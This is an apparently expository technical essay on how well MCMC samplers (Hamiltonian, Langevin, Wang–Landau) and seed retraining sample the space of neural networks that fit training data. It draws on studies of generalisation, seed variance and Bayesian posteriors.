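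Non-uniform sampling may not matter for someone who only wants a network that predicts well. Madhow and Wang extend their generalisation guarantee for classification to draws from a cross-entropy Boltzmann distribution, conditioned on the network fitting the data. But these draws are still not uniform, so measurements of volume or disagreement based on them would describe a different distribution.

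### Hamiltonian walks and how they get trapped

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, also called hybrid Monte Carlo, uses the gradient to take long steps that still have a good chance of acceptance. It treats the weights $w$ as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape of height $U(w)$, which is the loss plus a penalty on large weights. Each round begins with a random Gaussian momentum $p$. The program then follows the ball's motion for a while, using the total energy

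$$H(w, p) = \frac{|p|^2}{2m} + U(w)$$

where $m$ is an artificial mass. It accepts the end point with probability $\min(1, e^{-\Delta H/T})$, where $\Delta H$ is the change in total energy.

If the computer could follow the motion exactly, the total energy would never change and the program would accept every move, however far the ball had rolled. Real programs advance the ball in small steps, so the energy drifts, and the acceptance test corrects for this. The standard way of computing the steps works equally well backwards in time, so the long-run distribution is exactly the Boltzmann distribution for any step size. As with Metropolis, there is no useful general bound on how long it takes to reach that distribution.

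Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, show what goes wrong at finite time. Their network has 1,000 inputs and 50 hidden neurons, each connected to its own 20 inputs. Only the 1,000 weights into the hidden neurons can change. The labels are random, so there is no rule to learn, and the experiment concerns only the shape of the solution space.

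With 1,800 examples, gradient descent can only just find weights that fit. Zambon and colleagues started Hamiltonian walks from such weights at a low temperature. The training error stayed at zero and the average energy was comparable to that of the starting points, so a single run showed no sign of a problem. They then measured the cosine similarity between pairs of sampled weight vectors. It was close to 1 for pairs from the same run, but about 0.63 (an angle of roughly 51 degrees) for pairs from different runs. If the runs had converged, well-separated samples from the same run would have been no more similar than samples from different runs, but each walk had stayed close to its starting point.

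The walks were in the same piece of the version space, connected by winding paths of fitting networks that an unguided walk couldn't find. Zambon and colleagues showed this by running pairs of walks with a ratchet, a penalty that applies whenever the two walks move further apart than the smallest distance they have reached so far. The walks eventually met without crossing a significant energy barrier, and the training error stayed at zero. In the terms used for hit-and-run, the conductance is tiny but not zero.

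Raising the temperature a thousandfold kept the walks from getting trapped, but the networks then made mistakes on the training data. Reducing the number of examples from 1,800 to 200 also prevented trapping, and similarities within runs then had the same distribution as similarities between runs. This is encouraging for networks with many more weights than examples, but the walks could agree even if they all missed the same region.

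Even a converged walk of this kind samples an unusual part of the version space. Zambon and colleagues used the replica method to calculate the training error along direct paths between solutions, for a very wide version of the network with one example per ten weights. Errors appear as soon as a path between two uniform draws leaves either end, but a path between two low-temperature cross-entropy samples fits the data all the way along. The cross-entropy walk samples from deep inside a well-connected core, and typical members of the version space lie outside that core.

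### Langevin walks

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo redraws the momentum between journeys. Langevin dynamics adds friction and noise continuously instead:

$$dw = \frac{p}{m}\,dt, \qquad dp = -\gamma p\,dt - \nabla U(w)\,dt + \sqrt{2m\gamma T}\,dB$$

The friction $\gamma$ removes energy, and the random kicks $dB$ put it back at a rate that depends on the temperature. In continuous time, the walk converges to the same Boltzmann distribution as before. A computer has to use finite steps, which introduce error. Langevin programs usually have no acceptance test to correct this error, so the walk settles on a slightly wrong distribution, however long it runs.

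We can see the size of this error in a simpler version without momentum, which repeats $w \leftarrow w - hU'(w) + \sqrt{2hT}\,\xi$ with a fresh standard Gaussian $\xi$ each time. For a single weight with $U(w) = w^2/2$, the correct variance is $T$, but the walk reaches $T/(1 - h/2)$, which is about 5% too high when $h = 0.1$. Smaller steps reduce the error but make the walk slower.

The main advantage of Langevin walks is that they can use minibatches, small random subsets of the training data. Calculating the gradient on a minibatch is much faster, but it adds noise, which raises the walk's temperature by an unknown amount. *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (Zambon, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) estimates the variance of this noise and injects less noise of its own to compensate. It also increases the artificial masses of weights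 whose minibatch noise is too large.

In a test on a network with 11,160 weights, the Langevin walk and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave average losses, weight sizes and training errors that differed by about 2%. The discrepancy grew slightly at low temperatures, where both methods can get trapped and the results depend on the particular run. Matching three averages is a fairly weak test of a distribution in 11,160 dimensions, especially when the reference method can get trapped too. With about a million weights, the Hamiltonian walk could hardly move from its starting point in the time available, while the Langevin walk reached its equilibrium distance. The Langevin walk is therefore much more practical at that size, but there was no exact sampler to check it against.

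These walks were also outside the version space. The task was to sort random vectors into ten classes, and the noise left about a tenth of the vectors closer to the centre of a wrong class than to their own. A network would have had to memorise many exceptions to fit the training data perfectly. At $T = 10^{-7}$, the sampled networks misclassified 1.4% of the training examples and about 17% of the test examples. At $T = 3 \times 10^{-7}$, the training loss was higher, but the test error was only about 11.3%, close to the 11.2% that ordinary training reached when stopped at the best moment.

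### Wang–Landau sampling

Wang–Landau sampling, which the physicists Wang and Landau introduced in 2001, measures how much of weight space has each level of accuracy. For a network with binary weights, let $g(A, Q)$ be the number of weight settings that get $A$ training examples right and have test accuracy $Q$. If we knew $g$, a walk could visit every pair $(A, Q)$ equally often by favouring rare pairs over common ones. The algorithm learns $g$ during the walk, starting from the guess that it is 1 everywhere:

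1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies $(A', Q')$.
2. Accept the change with probability $\min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A', Q'))$.
3. Multiply the estimate of $g$ at the current pair by a factor $f$, initially $e \approx 2.718$, and add one to a histogram of visits. Do this even if the walk stayed put.
4. When the histogram is nearly flat, for example when every pair has at least 80% of the average number of visits, clear it and replace $f$ with $\sqrt{f}$.

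The steps repeat until $f$ is almost 1. At first, each visit raises the estimate sharply and pushes the walk elsewhere, so the walk explores quickly but the estimate is crude. Later visits make only small corrections.

The unit with nine weight settings shows why the histogram becomes flat. Six settings fit its training example and three don't. Suppose each proposal is a random choice from all nine, and the estimates have the correct ratio of 2 to 1. When the walk is at a setting that doesn't fit, it proposes a fitting one with probability 6/9 and accepts it half the time. When it is at a fitting setting, it proposes one that doesn't fit with probability 3/9 and always accepts it. Both moves happen with probability 1/3, so the walk spends half its time in each group. Any other ratio of estimates would make the walk visit one group more often than the other, and step 3 would raise that group's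 estimate.

This procedure can also cross gaps that trap a Metropolis walk. In the example with the adjustable centre, a Wang–Landau walk over training accuracy spends half its time on settings with one mistake, so it moves freely between the two intervals of settings that fit the data. *Density of states in neural networks* (2024) applied the algorithm earlier, but measured only training loss. It describes how the algorithm pushes the walk away from regions of weight space it has already visited, especially in the early phases.

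A flat histogram doesn't prove that the walk has visited every region of weight space, because the histogram records only accuracies, and two distant regions can have the same training and test accuracy. If one of them is hard to reach, the walk can fill the histogram evenly without visiting it, and the estimate of $g$ will leave out its volume.

The formal guarantee is also narrower than people sometimes suggest. Jacob and Ryder (2011) proved in *The Wang-Landau algorithm reaches the flat histogram criterion in finite time* that step 4 is certain to happen for an update rule equivalent to the one above. Another common rule can fail when the target is to visit some bins more than others. Their basic proof assumes that a single proposal can reach any point in the space, which isn't true if we flip only a few weights out of thousands. They expect that their assumptions can be relaxed, but the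 result still gives no practical limit on the number of steps.

Replica exchange speeds up the search by dividing the accuracies into overlapping ranges, with a separate walk in each. When two walks are both in the overlap between their ranges, the program sometimes proposes that they swap networks. If walk 1 is at $x$ with estimate $g_1$ and walk 2 is at $y$ with estimate $g_2$, it accepts the swap with probability

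$$\min\left(1, \frac{g_1(x)\,g_2(y)}{g_1(y)\,g_2(x)}\right)$$

where $g_1(x)$ means the estimate at the accuracies of $x$. A network can thus travel across the whole range by passing from walk to walk. Each estimate is correct only up to a constant factor, so at the end the program shifts the curves of $\log g$ up or down until they agree in the overlaps.

### Typical fits to as many as 600 images

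Pakman and colleagues used this method to study training sets far too large for guess and check. Their base network has a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across the image, followed by two fully connected layers. They also tried a version with an extra convolutional layer and another with 128 hidden neurons instead of 64. All the weights are binary. The task was to sort MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing into ten classes.

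Among the weight settings that fit all the training images, the estimated volume peaks at one test accuracy and falls off steeply on either side, so a uniform draw would almost certainly have an accuracy near that peak. The table compares the peak accuracy with the accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent (GD) and stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each cell gives the results for 30, 300 and 600 training images.

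| Data and network | Test accuracy of a typical random fit, % | Lead of GD, points | Lead of SGD, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5, 66.6, 75.0 | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5, 70.5, 72.9 | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9, 68.7, 77.1 | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7, 62.1, 67.3 | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
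| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4, 61.5, 65.6 | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4, 62.0, 68.1 | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

Training beat the typical random fit in all 36 comparisons, and its lead was always smaller with 300 images than with 30. From 300 to 600 images, however, the lead grew in four of the twelve cases: GD and SGD with the deeper network on MNIST, and SGD with the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST. None of these increases is larger than the stated spread of the training results, so they may be noise.

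Gradient descent's advantage, measured by the ratio of errors, grew between 30 and 600 images for all three networks on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST it shrank for all three, for example from 1.7 to 1.4 for the base network. I therefore read the result as good evidence that typical fits improve quickly with more data, but weaker evidence that they are catching up with trained networks.

These estimates took a lot of computing. Every proposal required running the network on the training images and all 10,000 test images. The longest run, for the wider network with 600 MNIST images, took 645 hours, or almost four weeks, and about 969 million steps per walk. Each walk accepted around 40% of its proposals and typically flipped at least three weights at a time, so the average weight flipped thousands of times. Even so, the walks may not have covered the version space.

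To keep the computation manageable, Pakman and colleagues restricted the accuracies the walks could visit. The walks could make at most five mistakes on the training set, and test accuracy had to stay within a band about ten percentage points wide. They placed the band by trial and error so that it contained the peak. They would therefore have missed any volume far outside the band unless the initial trials had found it. In several cases the band also can't include the accuracy of the trained networks. With 600 MNIST images, for example, gradient descent reaches a test accuracy 13.5 points above the base network's peak, so the estimates don't show how rare networks that accurate are.

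The limit of five mistakes could also trap a walk. A Wang–Landau walk moves between separate regions of settings that fit the data by passing through settings that don't, and some pairs of regions may be connected only through settings with more than five mistakes. Swapping networks between walks doesn't help if they all have the same limit.

Repeated runs are one way to look for such problems. Pakman and colleagues plotted the density curves from four independent runs for one case, the deeper network with 30 MNIST images, to illustrate how much the estimates vary. They gave no margin of error for the random fits in the other cases, which hardly matters for a lead of 30 points but does matter for changes of one or two points between training set sizes.

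They also question how much the volume hypothesis explains. Whether a network "generalises well" depends on the test data, so weight space has no fixed region of good networks. They think such networks fill a large volume because of the bias towards simple functions. On this view, randomly sampled networks that fit the data do well when the correct rule is simple for the architecture, but there is no reason to expect them to do well when the rule is arbitrary.

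### Small networks where random fits win

Yang, Zhang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about random fits in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025; journal version 2026). They combined Wang–Landau sampling with molecular dynamics, which moves the weights by equations of motion, as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does. They define entropy as the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test performance. In four machine learning tasks, the networks with the highest entropy at low training loss generally did better on test data than networks trained with SGD and similar methods.

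*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had earlier found the same for a small network that classified points arranged in spirals. The test accuracy of that network's highest-entropy state rose with depth, whereas Peleg and Hein's image classifiers, found by guess and check, became less accurate with depth. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang et al., 2025) reports an even larger advantage for high-entropy states in grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it generalises. An experimental optimiser based on the same walk removed the delay.

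The amount of training data can't be the whole explanation for the conflict. Pakman and colleagues suggest it as the explanation because Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images while Yang and colleagues worked with large samples. But the MNIST experiment by Yang and colleagues used only 250 training images, fewer than the 300 and 600 with which Pakman and colleagues still found a clear lead for gradient descent. That experiment differs in the size of its network, which had just 362 weights.

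| Study | Weights | Training examples per weight | What the walk samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakman and colleagues, base network | 75,958 | 0.0004 to 0.008 | Volume of binary settings at each training and test accuracy, within limits |
| Yang and colleagues, MNIST | 362 | 0.69 | Volume of continuous settings at each training loss and smoothed test accuracy |
| Zambon and colleagues, 2025 | 1,000 | 0.2 or 1.8 | Cross-entropy Boltzmann distribution |
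| Zambon and colleagues, 2026 | 11,160 to 1,006,110 | 5 | An approximation to a cross-entropy Boltzmann distribution |

The number of examples per weight may therefore matter more than the total number of examples. Yang and colleagues found a larger advantage in narrower networks, and in one of their tasks it had faded by a width of 1,000. But random fits can also improve with width. Doubling the hidden layer improved the typical fit by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five of the six cases that Pakman and colleagues tested. Gradient descent improved in all six. Its lead over the typical fit shrank by 1.2 to 1.6 points on MNIST but grew by 0.7 to 2.4 points on Fashion-MNIST.

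The difference in what the walks measure could also contribute to the disagreement. Yang and colleagues compare networks with the same training loss and confine each weight to the range $\pm 2/\sqrt{W}$, where $W$ is the network's width. Within this range, a network can't reduce its loss just by scaling up all its weights, so networks with low loss probably classify the training data by a wide margin. Pakman and colleagues count every network that gets the training labels right, however narrowly. Running both measurements on the same small network, and then on wider versions of it, would show how much of the disagreement comes from what is measured and how much from the size of the network.

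## Retraining with new random seeds

Most people who want several networks that fit the same data retrain the network with a new random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices, instead of running a sampler. Retraining works for any network that people can train. Each run starts afresh, so it can't get stuck near an earlier result as a random walk can. But the distribution of the results depends on the training procedure and need not be uniform over the version space.

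### What a seed changes

The seed usually determines the initial weights. As Bethard explains in *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), it may also determine which examples go into each minibatch and which neurons dropout disables at each step to make the network more robust. In image tasks, it also determines the augmentations, which are random flips, shifts and cut-outs of the training images. The architecture, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, regularisation and stopping rule stay the same in every run.

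Seed retraining returns a function $f$ with a probability equal to the share of random starts and random choices that lead to $f$. Even in a tiny network, this probability can differ from the share of the fitting volume that $f$ occupies. The earlier network with an adjustable centre $c$ fits its data when $c$ is between −2.5 and −1 or between 1 and 4, so a uniform draw lands in the left interval a third of the time. Suppose each training run starts at a random $c$ between −4 and 4 and moves to the nearest value that fits. Half of the runs then end in the left interval, because every start below 0 leads there. About 44% of the runs start at a value that doesn't fit, and they all stop just inside the edge of an interval, where there is almost no volume.

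### Where least squares ends up

For a linear model we can work out exactly which solution each seed reaches. Let $f_w(x) = w \cdot x$, with fewer training examples than weights, so that many weight vectors fit the data exactly. When gradient descent processes example $i$ with a squared-error loss and step size $\eta$, it makes the update

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

The part in brackets is a single number, so the update only adds a multiple of $x_i$ to the weights. However many steps we take, and in whatever order, the total change is a weighted sum of training inputs. We can therefore split the starting weights into two parts, $w_0 = w_\parallel + w_\perp$, where $w_\parallel$ is a weighted sum of training inputs and $w_\perp$ is at right angles to all of them. Training never changes $w_\perp$. It replaces $w_\parallel$ with $w^*$, the only weighted sum of training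 inputs that fits the data. If the steps are small enough for training to converge, each run ends at

$$w_{\text{final}} = w^* + w_\perp$$

If the weights start at zero, $w_\perp$ is zero and every run ends at $w^*$, whatever batch order the seed produces, even if infinitely many other solutions exist. $w^*$ is the minimum-norm solution, because every other solution is $w^*$ plus a nonzero vector at right angles to it, and is therefore longer.

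For example, suppose the only training input is (1, 1), with label 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit it. Training from zero ends at (1, 1). Training from (0.5, −0.1), where $w_\perp = (0.3, -0.3)$, ends at (1.3, 0.7). The two solutions predict 1 and 1.3 for the new input (1, 0).

The spread between seeds therefore depends on how far apart the starting points are. If each starting weight is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the prediction for (1, 0) has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$. The Bayesian posterior has the same spread if the prior is the same Gaussian, because conditioning on the data also fixes the part of the weights along the training inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. In this one case, retraining with new seeds samples exactly from the posterior. But if we start with $\sigma = 0.1$ and our prior has $\sigma = 1$, the standard deviation of the predictions is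 ten times too small.

Regularisation can remove even this variation. Weight decay multiplies all the weights by a number slightly below 1 at each step, and fitting the data does not restore $w_\perp$. If the factor is 0.999, less than a ten-thousandth of $w_\perp$ is left after 10,000 steps. All seeds then give practically the same network, although the same set of networks fits the data as before.

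Training a classifier can have the same effect without weight decay. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, cite a 2018 proof by Soudry and colleagues that gradient descent on logistic regression converges to the widest-margin solution. Logistic regression is a single neuron trained with cross-entropy loss. In the earlier example with training inputs (0, 1) and (1, −1), both labelled +1, the version space is a 45-degree slice, and the widest-margin direction is (2, 1), at about 27 degrees. If training runs for long enough, the neuron labels the new input (1, −2.5) as −1 whatever the seed, while a uniform draw from the version space does so only 52% of the time.

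The starting distribution also affects the results of models that aren't linear, such as epidemic models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues fitted a standard epidemic model to simulated infections from the start of an outbreak. The model has a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$, but the early data determine only the growth rate, $\beta - 1/D$. If infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day, the data fit both $D = 1$ day with $\beta = 1.1$ and $D = 20$ days with $\beta = 0.15$. The first pair predicts that about 0.4% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 30%. The researchers found that the forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which gradient descent started, and that drawing this value from a different distribution gave a different distribution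 of forecasts.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" calls a training pipeline "underspecified" if it could return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. This is a looser condition than belonging to the version space, because the models don't have to fit the training set perfectly.

### Distance in weight space

Deep networks start from random weights, so networks trained with different seeds can differ more. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained three kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and compared the weights of networks trained from different random starts. The weight vectors were nearly at right angles to each other.

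A large distance in weight space between networks trained from different seeds is weak evidence of variety. Two independent random vectors with a million entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.001, so the starting points are already almost at right angles. Two networks can also be far apart only because their hidden neurons are in a different order.

*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) reports that networks with different starting weights and batch orders reliably end up in different basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss on the straight line between them. It also cites work by Frankle and colleagues, who found that runs end in the same basin if they share enough of their early training, even if their batch orders differ afterwards. A new seed therefore has to apply from the start of training to reach a different basin.

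Fort and colleagues also checked whether networks with distant weights make different predictions. Networks saved at different times during one run, or sampled from the region around its end point, agreed much more with each other than with networks trained from other starts. Two independently trained networks can usually be joined by a curved path of low loss. Fort and colleagues found that accuracy stays roughly constant along this path while the predictions change.

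They then compared retraining with a Langevin-type walk that periodically raises its learning rate to leave one solution and move to another. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, successive solutions from one walk differed less from each other than independently trained networks did.

Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network without thresholds leaves its classifications unchanged, so nearly all the volume of the version space inside a ball is close to the ball's surface. With 10,000 weights, the probability that a uniformly drawn weight vector has less than 99% of the maximum length is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. The length of a trained weight vector instead depends on the starting scale, the learning rate and the weight decay, which are the same for every seed.

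### Ordinary test images

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) contains the most detailed measurements of seed variation. Jordan trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. The longest of these runs made 64 passes through the training data and reached an average test accuracy of 94.42%. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst.

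Even this small spread comes mostly from which images happen to be in the test set. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, these runs were only 0.02 points better than average.

To estimate how much real variation there is, he compared the observed spread with what we would see if a run's mistakes on different images were independent. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that misclassify test image $i$. With independent mistakes, the variance of test accuracy over $n$ images would be

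$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1 - \varepsilon_i)$$

This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value is 0.149. The small excess in variance comes from runs that are better or worse on examples in general. Jordan estimates from this excess that accuracy on unlimited fresh data from the same source would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

Individual pairs of images fit the same pattern. In one pair, 36.2% of the networks classified the first image correctly and 60.7% classified the second correctly. If the mistakes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right. The actual share was 21.83%.

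Networks trained with different seeds are almost equally accurate, but they get some different images wrong. In longer runs of 128 passes, two networks with different seeds gave different labels to 5.19% of test images. A formula from Fort and colleagues implies that two networks with an error rate of 5.6% would disagree on about 10.8% of images if their mistakes were unrelated. The actual figure is about half that because some images are hard for almost every network.

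Is 5.19% too little? One way to judge is to ask whether the seeds' votes match the frequencies of the true labels. Suppose that, among all the images that 30% of networks label "cat", 30% really are cats, and that the same holds for every class and percentage. Jiang and colleagues, who discovered in 2021 that this is roughly true of trained networks, called it class-wise calibration. It has a simple consequence. Consider the images to which a share $q_c$ of networks gives each label $c$. Two networks disagree on such an image with probability

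$$\sum_c q_c(1 - q_c)$$

If the true label is $c$ with probability $q_c$, and a random network predicts $c$ with the same probability, the error rate is $\sum_c q_c(1 - q_c)$. Two random networks disagree at this same rate, so the average disagreement between two seeds equals their average error. Jordan's figures of 5.19% and roughly 5.6% are close to equal, though they come from different training lengths.

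Uniform draws have the same property when the true rule comes from the prior. Networks retrained with new seeds have it at least approximately without that assumption, so on ordinary inputs their disagreement roughly matches their error rate. This doesn't show that retraining samples the version space uniformly, because many distributions over networks are calibrated, including one that always returns a perfect classifier.

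We can't infer much about uniformity from the narrow spread in accuracy across seeds either. Pakman and colleagues found that most fitting networks, by volume, also have nearly the same test accuracy, though it is lower than the accuracy training reaches.

Some training procedures are less stable. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise sentences with the same meaning. He estimated the standard deviation on fresh data at 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one, so some of the larger model's seeds really were much better than others. Short training also increases the variation between seeds. After four passes through CIFAR-10, the standard deviation on fresh data was 0.52 points, about 16 times as large as after 64 passes.

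### A tiny change is enough

With long training, varying the starting weights alone produces almost as much variation in test accuracy as varying the starting weights, the batch order and the augmentations together, so the three do not each contribute a share. Jordan varied only the starting weights in 4,000 runs of 64 passes and got a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 when he varied everything.

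He then multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 and kept everything else the same. After 128 passes, the network disagreed with the unmodified network on 5.14% of test images, barely less than the 5.19% for two different seeds. This replicates a 2021 finding by Summers and Dinneen. In the least-squares model, the same change would move the final weights by at most 0.1% of that starting weight, but training a deep network amplifies the change.

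Fort and colleagues had found that the starting weights matter more than the batch order, and the batch order matters more at high learning rates. They used different networks and shorter training in most of their tests, and Jordan also sees a difference between the sources of randomness when training is short. Fort and colleagues even found some variation between runs on graphics processors with the same starting weights and batches, because the hardware didn't repeat its calculations exactly.

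Training is so sensitive to small changes that almost any of them is enough to produce a typical set of seed-trained networks. For the same reason, adding more sources of randomness to the seed won't make the set much more varied. The spread comes from the training process, so we have to change that process to get a different spread.

### Inputs that differ from the training data

Networks trained with different seeds can perform similarly on ordinary images but differ more on unusual ones. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, with an average accuracy of 71.0%, and tested them on five sets of images. ImageNet-V2 was collected using a process modeled on the original, while the last three sets in the table were designed to differ from the training data.

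| Test set | Estimated standard deviation on fresh data, points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The spread in accuracy across seeds is more than seven times as wide for sketches as for ordinary images. Among 50 runs, the best and worst typically differ by more than one point on sketches. A seed's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicts how well it will do on the shifted sets. Success on one shifted set also rarely carries over to another, except between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like images.

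D'Amour and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of tasks. They trained 50 copies of a larger ImageNet network that differed only in their seeds, and all scored close to 75.9% on ordinary images, with a spread of 0.11 points. They ran similar experiments on medical images, language and health records, though some experiments changed another small part of the pipeline instead of the seed. They then ran stress tests on the models, which check properties that matter in use but that ordinary test data don't cover. In every area, they found models that looked equivalent on ordinary data but behaved differently in the stress tests.

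Stress tests often use fewer images than the main test set, and measured accuracies vary more on a small test set, even if the networks are equally good. Jordan's estimates correct for this and still show a clear difference, so the conclusion about shifted images holds. The raw spreads in other studies may be inflated.

To explain why networks with equal accuracy can respond differently to a shift, D'Amour and colleagues analysed a model with one hidden layer in which the seed sets the first layer's weights and training changes only the second. The second layer starts at zero, so for each seed the model ends at the minimum-norm solution, as in least squares. In very large models of this kind, any two seeds give the same error on unshifted data, but their predictions are nearly as different as that error allows. They then searched for small shifts of all the inputs that would hurt one particular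 seed, and found some that roughly tripled that seed's error but left the error of other seeds almost unchanged.

Each network therefore has its own weakness, and a distribution shift that doesn't target any of these weaknesses may reduce every network's accuracy equally. The spread in accuracy on a dataset like ImageNet-Sketch can then be small even if the networks make very different mistakes, so it is better to compare their predictions on each input.

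Fort and colleagues showed pictures of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has no class for them. They measured the divergence between the networks' predicted probabilities, which is zero when all the predictions match. The divergence was 0.384 for networks from independent starts, 0.153 for networks from different stages of one run, and 0.034 for one common way of sampling around a single solution. Changing the seed therefore varied the predictions much more than these local methods did, but the comparison doesn't measure how much they would vary across uniform draws.

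### How close seeds come to a posterior

Mingard and colleagues estimated how often training reaches each function and compared this frequency with the function's probability under the Bayesian posterior.

In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even from odd digits in MNIST. They repeated the training a million times on the same 10,000 images, stopped each run as soon as the network fitted all of them, and recorded its labels for 100 test images. Two networks counted as the same function if these 100 labels matched. There are about $10^{30}$ possible sets of labels, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the training runs and also dominated the posterior. For most of these, the probability of reaching the function by training and its posterior probability agreed to within a factor of ten. The functions that appeared in both samples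 made up 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The average error on the test images was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the posterior draws.

Mingard and colleagues approximated the posterior by replacing the network with a Gaussian process, which describes a randomly initialised network in the limit of infinite width and is much easier to sample. They treated the labels as target values of −1 and +1, so the posterior gives more weight to networks whose scores are close to those targets. The version space, by contrast, includes every network whose scores have the right sign. Training used the same targets, which may have made the distribution of trained networks more like the posterior. In other experiments they conditioned only on the labels being right, which is closer to a uniform draw but requires a further approximation. The correlation was still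 strong but less exact.

Agreement over $10^{30}$ functions is also less demanding than it sounds. Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different test images are roughly independent, both in training and in the posterior. If so, the probability of a set of 100 labels is roughly the product of 100 probabilities, one per image. The two methods then agree on the functions if they agree on how hard each of the 100 images is, which is still an impressive match.

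How closely retraining matches the posterior also depends on the data. When Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones, the trained networks had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.80% for the posterior samples. Training still found almost all the functions with high posterior probability, but only 24.3% of runs ended at one of them. The other runs ended at functions that never appeared among the posterior samples, so the retrained networks varied more than the posterior samples did. Mingard and colleagues think that training follows the posterior only when some functions have far more volume than others, and noisy labels weaken that imbalance.

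In 2026, Pakman and colleagues reported an accuracy gap between typical random fits and trained networks. This doesn't necessarily contradict the five-year-old results from Mingard and colleagues, because Pakman and colleagues used binary weights and at most 600 images. Mingard and colleagues saw a much closer match as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues avoided the infinite-width approximation by running several long Hamiltonian walks on modern networks, using the whole training set for every gradient and hundreds of Google's TPU chips in parallel. They compared the walks with deep ensembles, which average the predicted probabilities of several networks trained with different seeds. The ensembles predicted well, but their probabilities differed noticeably from those of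 the walks.

Izmailov and colleagues report that the posterior samples from their walks did surprisingly badly when the test data differed from the training data. Accuracy is therefore a separate goal from closeness to the posterior, and a deep ensemble can be accurate without being close to the posterior. The walks are also an imperfect reference, because they may have stayed near their starting points, as those of Zambon and colleagues did.

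One likely reason for the difference is that each training run contributes a single point. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), a tutorial, points out that retraining can find several separate peaks of the posterior but doesn't estimate the uncertainty around each peak. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) tried to fix this by combining retraining with methods such as dropout that add random variation around each solution. On CIFAR images and a toy problem, the resulting ensembles came closer to the posterior than ordinary deep ensembles in several settings.

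The missing variation may not matter for ordinary predictions. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared deep ensembles with ensembles in which every member is itself an approximate posterior around one solution. Once the ensembles were large enough, the plain deep ensembles generally did as well or better on data like the training data. The paper describes the Hamiltonian experiment by Izmailov and colleagues as the largest completed so far, so nobody had yet checked whether the difference in predicted probabilities persists in much larger networks.

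### The spread depends on the fixed settings

Peleg and Hein's test with two scales of starting weights showed that the results of training depend on its settings, which wouldn't happen if training sampled uniformly. Batch size also affects the results. When Mingard and colleagues trained their digit network with the Adam optimiser and cross-entropy loss, the average error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images, 2.20% with batches of 128 and 2.67% with batches of 512. All these networks fitted the training set perfectly. The uniform distribution has only one average error, so at least two of these three averages must differ from it.

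The amount of variation between seeds also depends on the learning rate and batch size. Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022), in *Representational Multiplicity Should Be Exposed, Not Eliminated*, trained groups of small image classifiers, using a different learning rate or batch size for each group. Within each group, the classifiers differed only in their seeds. They stopped training at the same accuracy in every group and measured how much the predictions for each image varied. Low learning rates and large batches gave less variation, both on ordinary images and on images from other sources. A researcher using large batches would therefore conclude that the data determine the predictions more firmly than a researcher using small batches would, even with the same data.

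Augmentation also reduces the variance between runs. Jordan lowered the average accuracy of his CIFAR-10 networks to 87.5%, first by removing 80% of the training images and then, separately, by switching off augmentation. The variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation as it was with fewer images.

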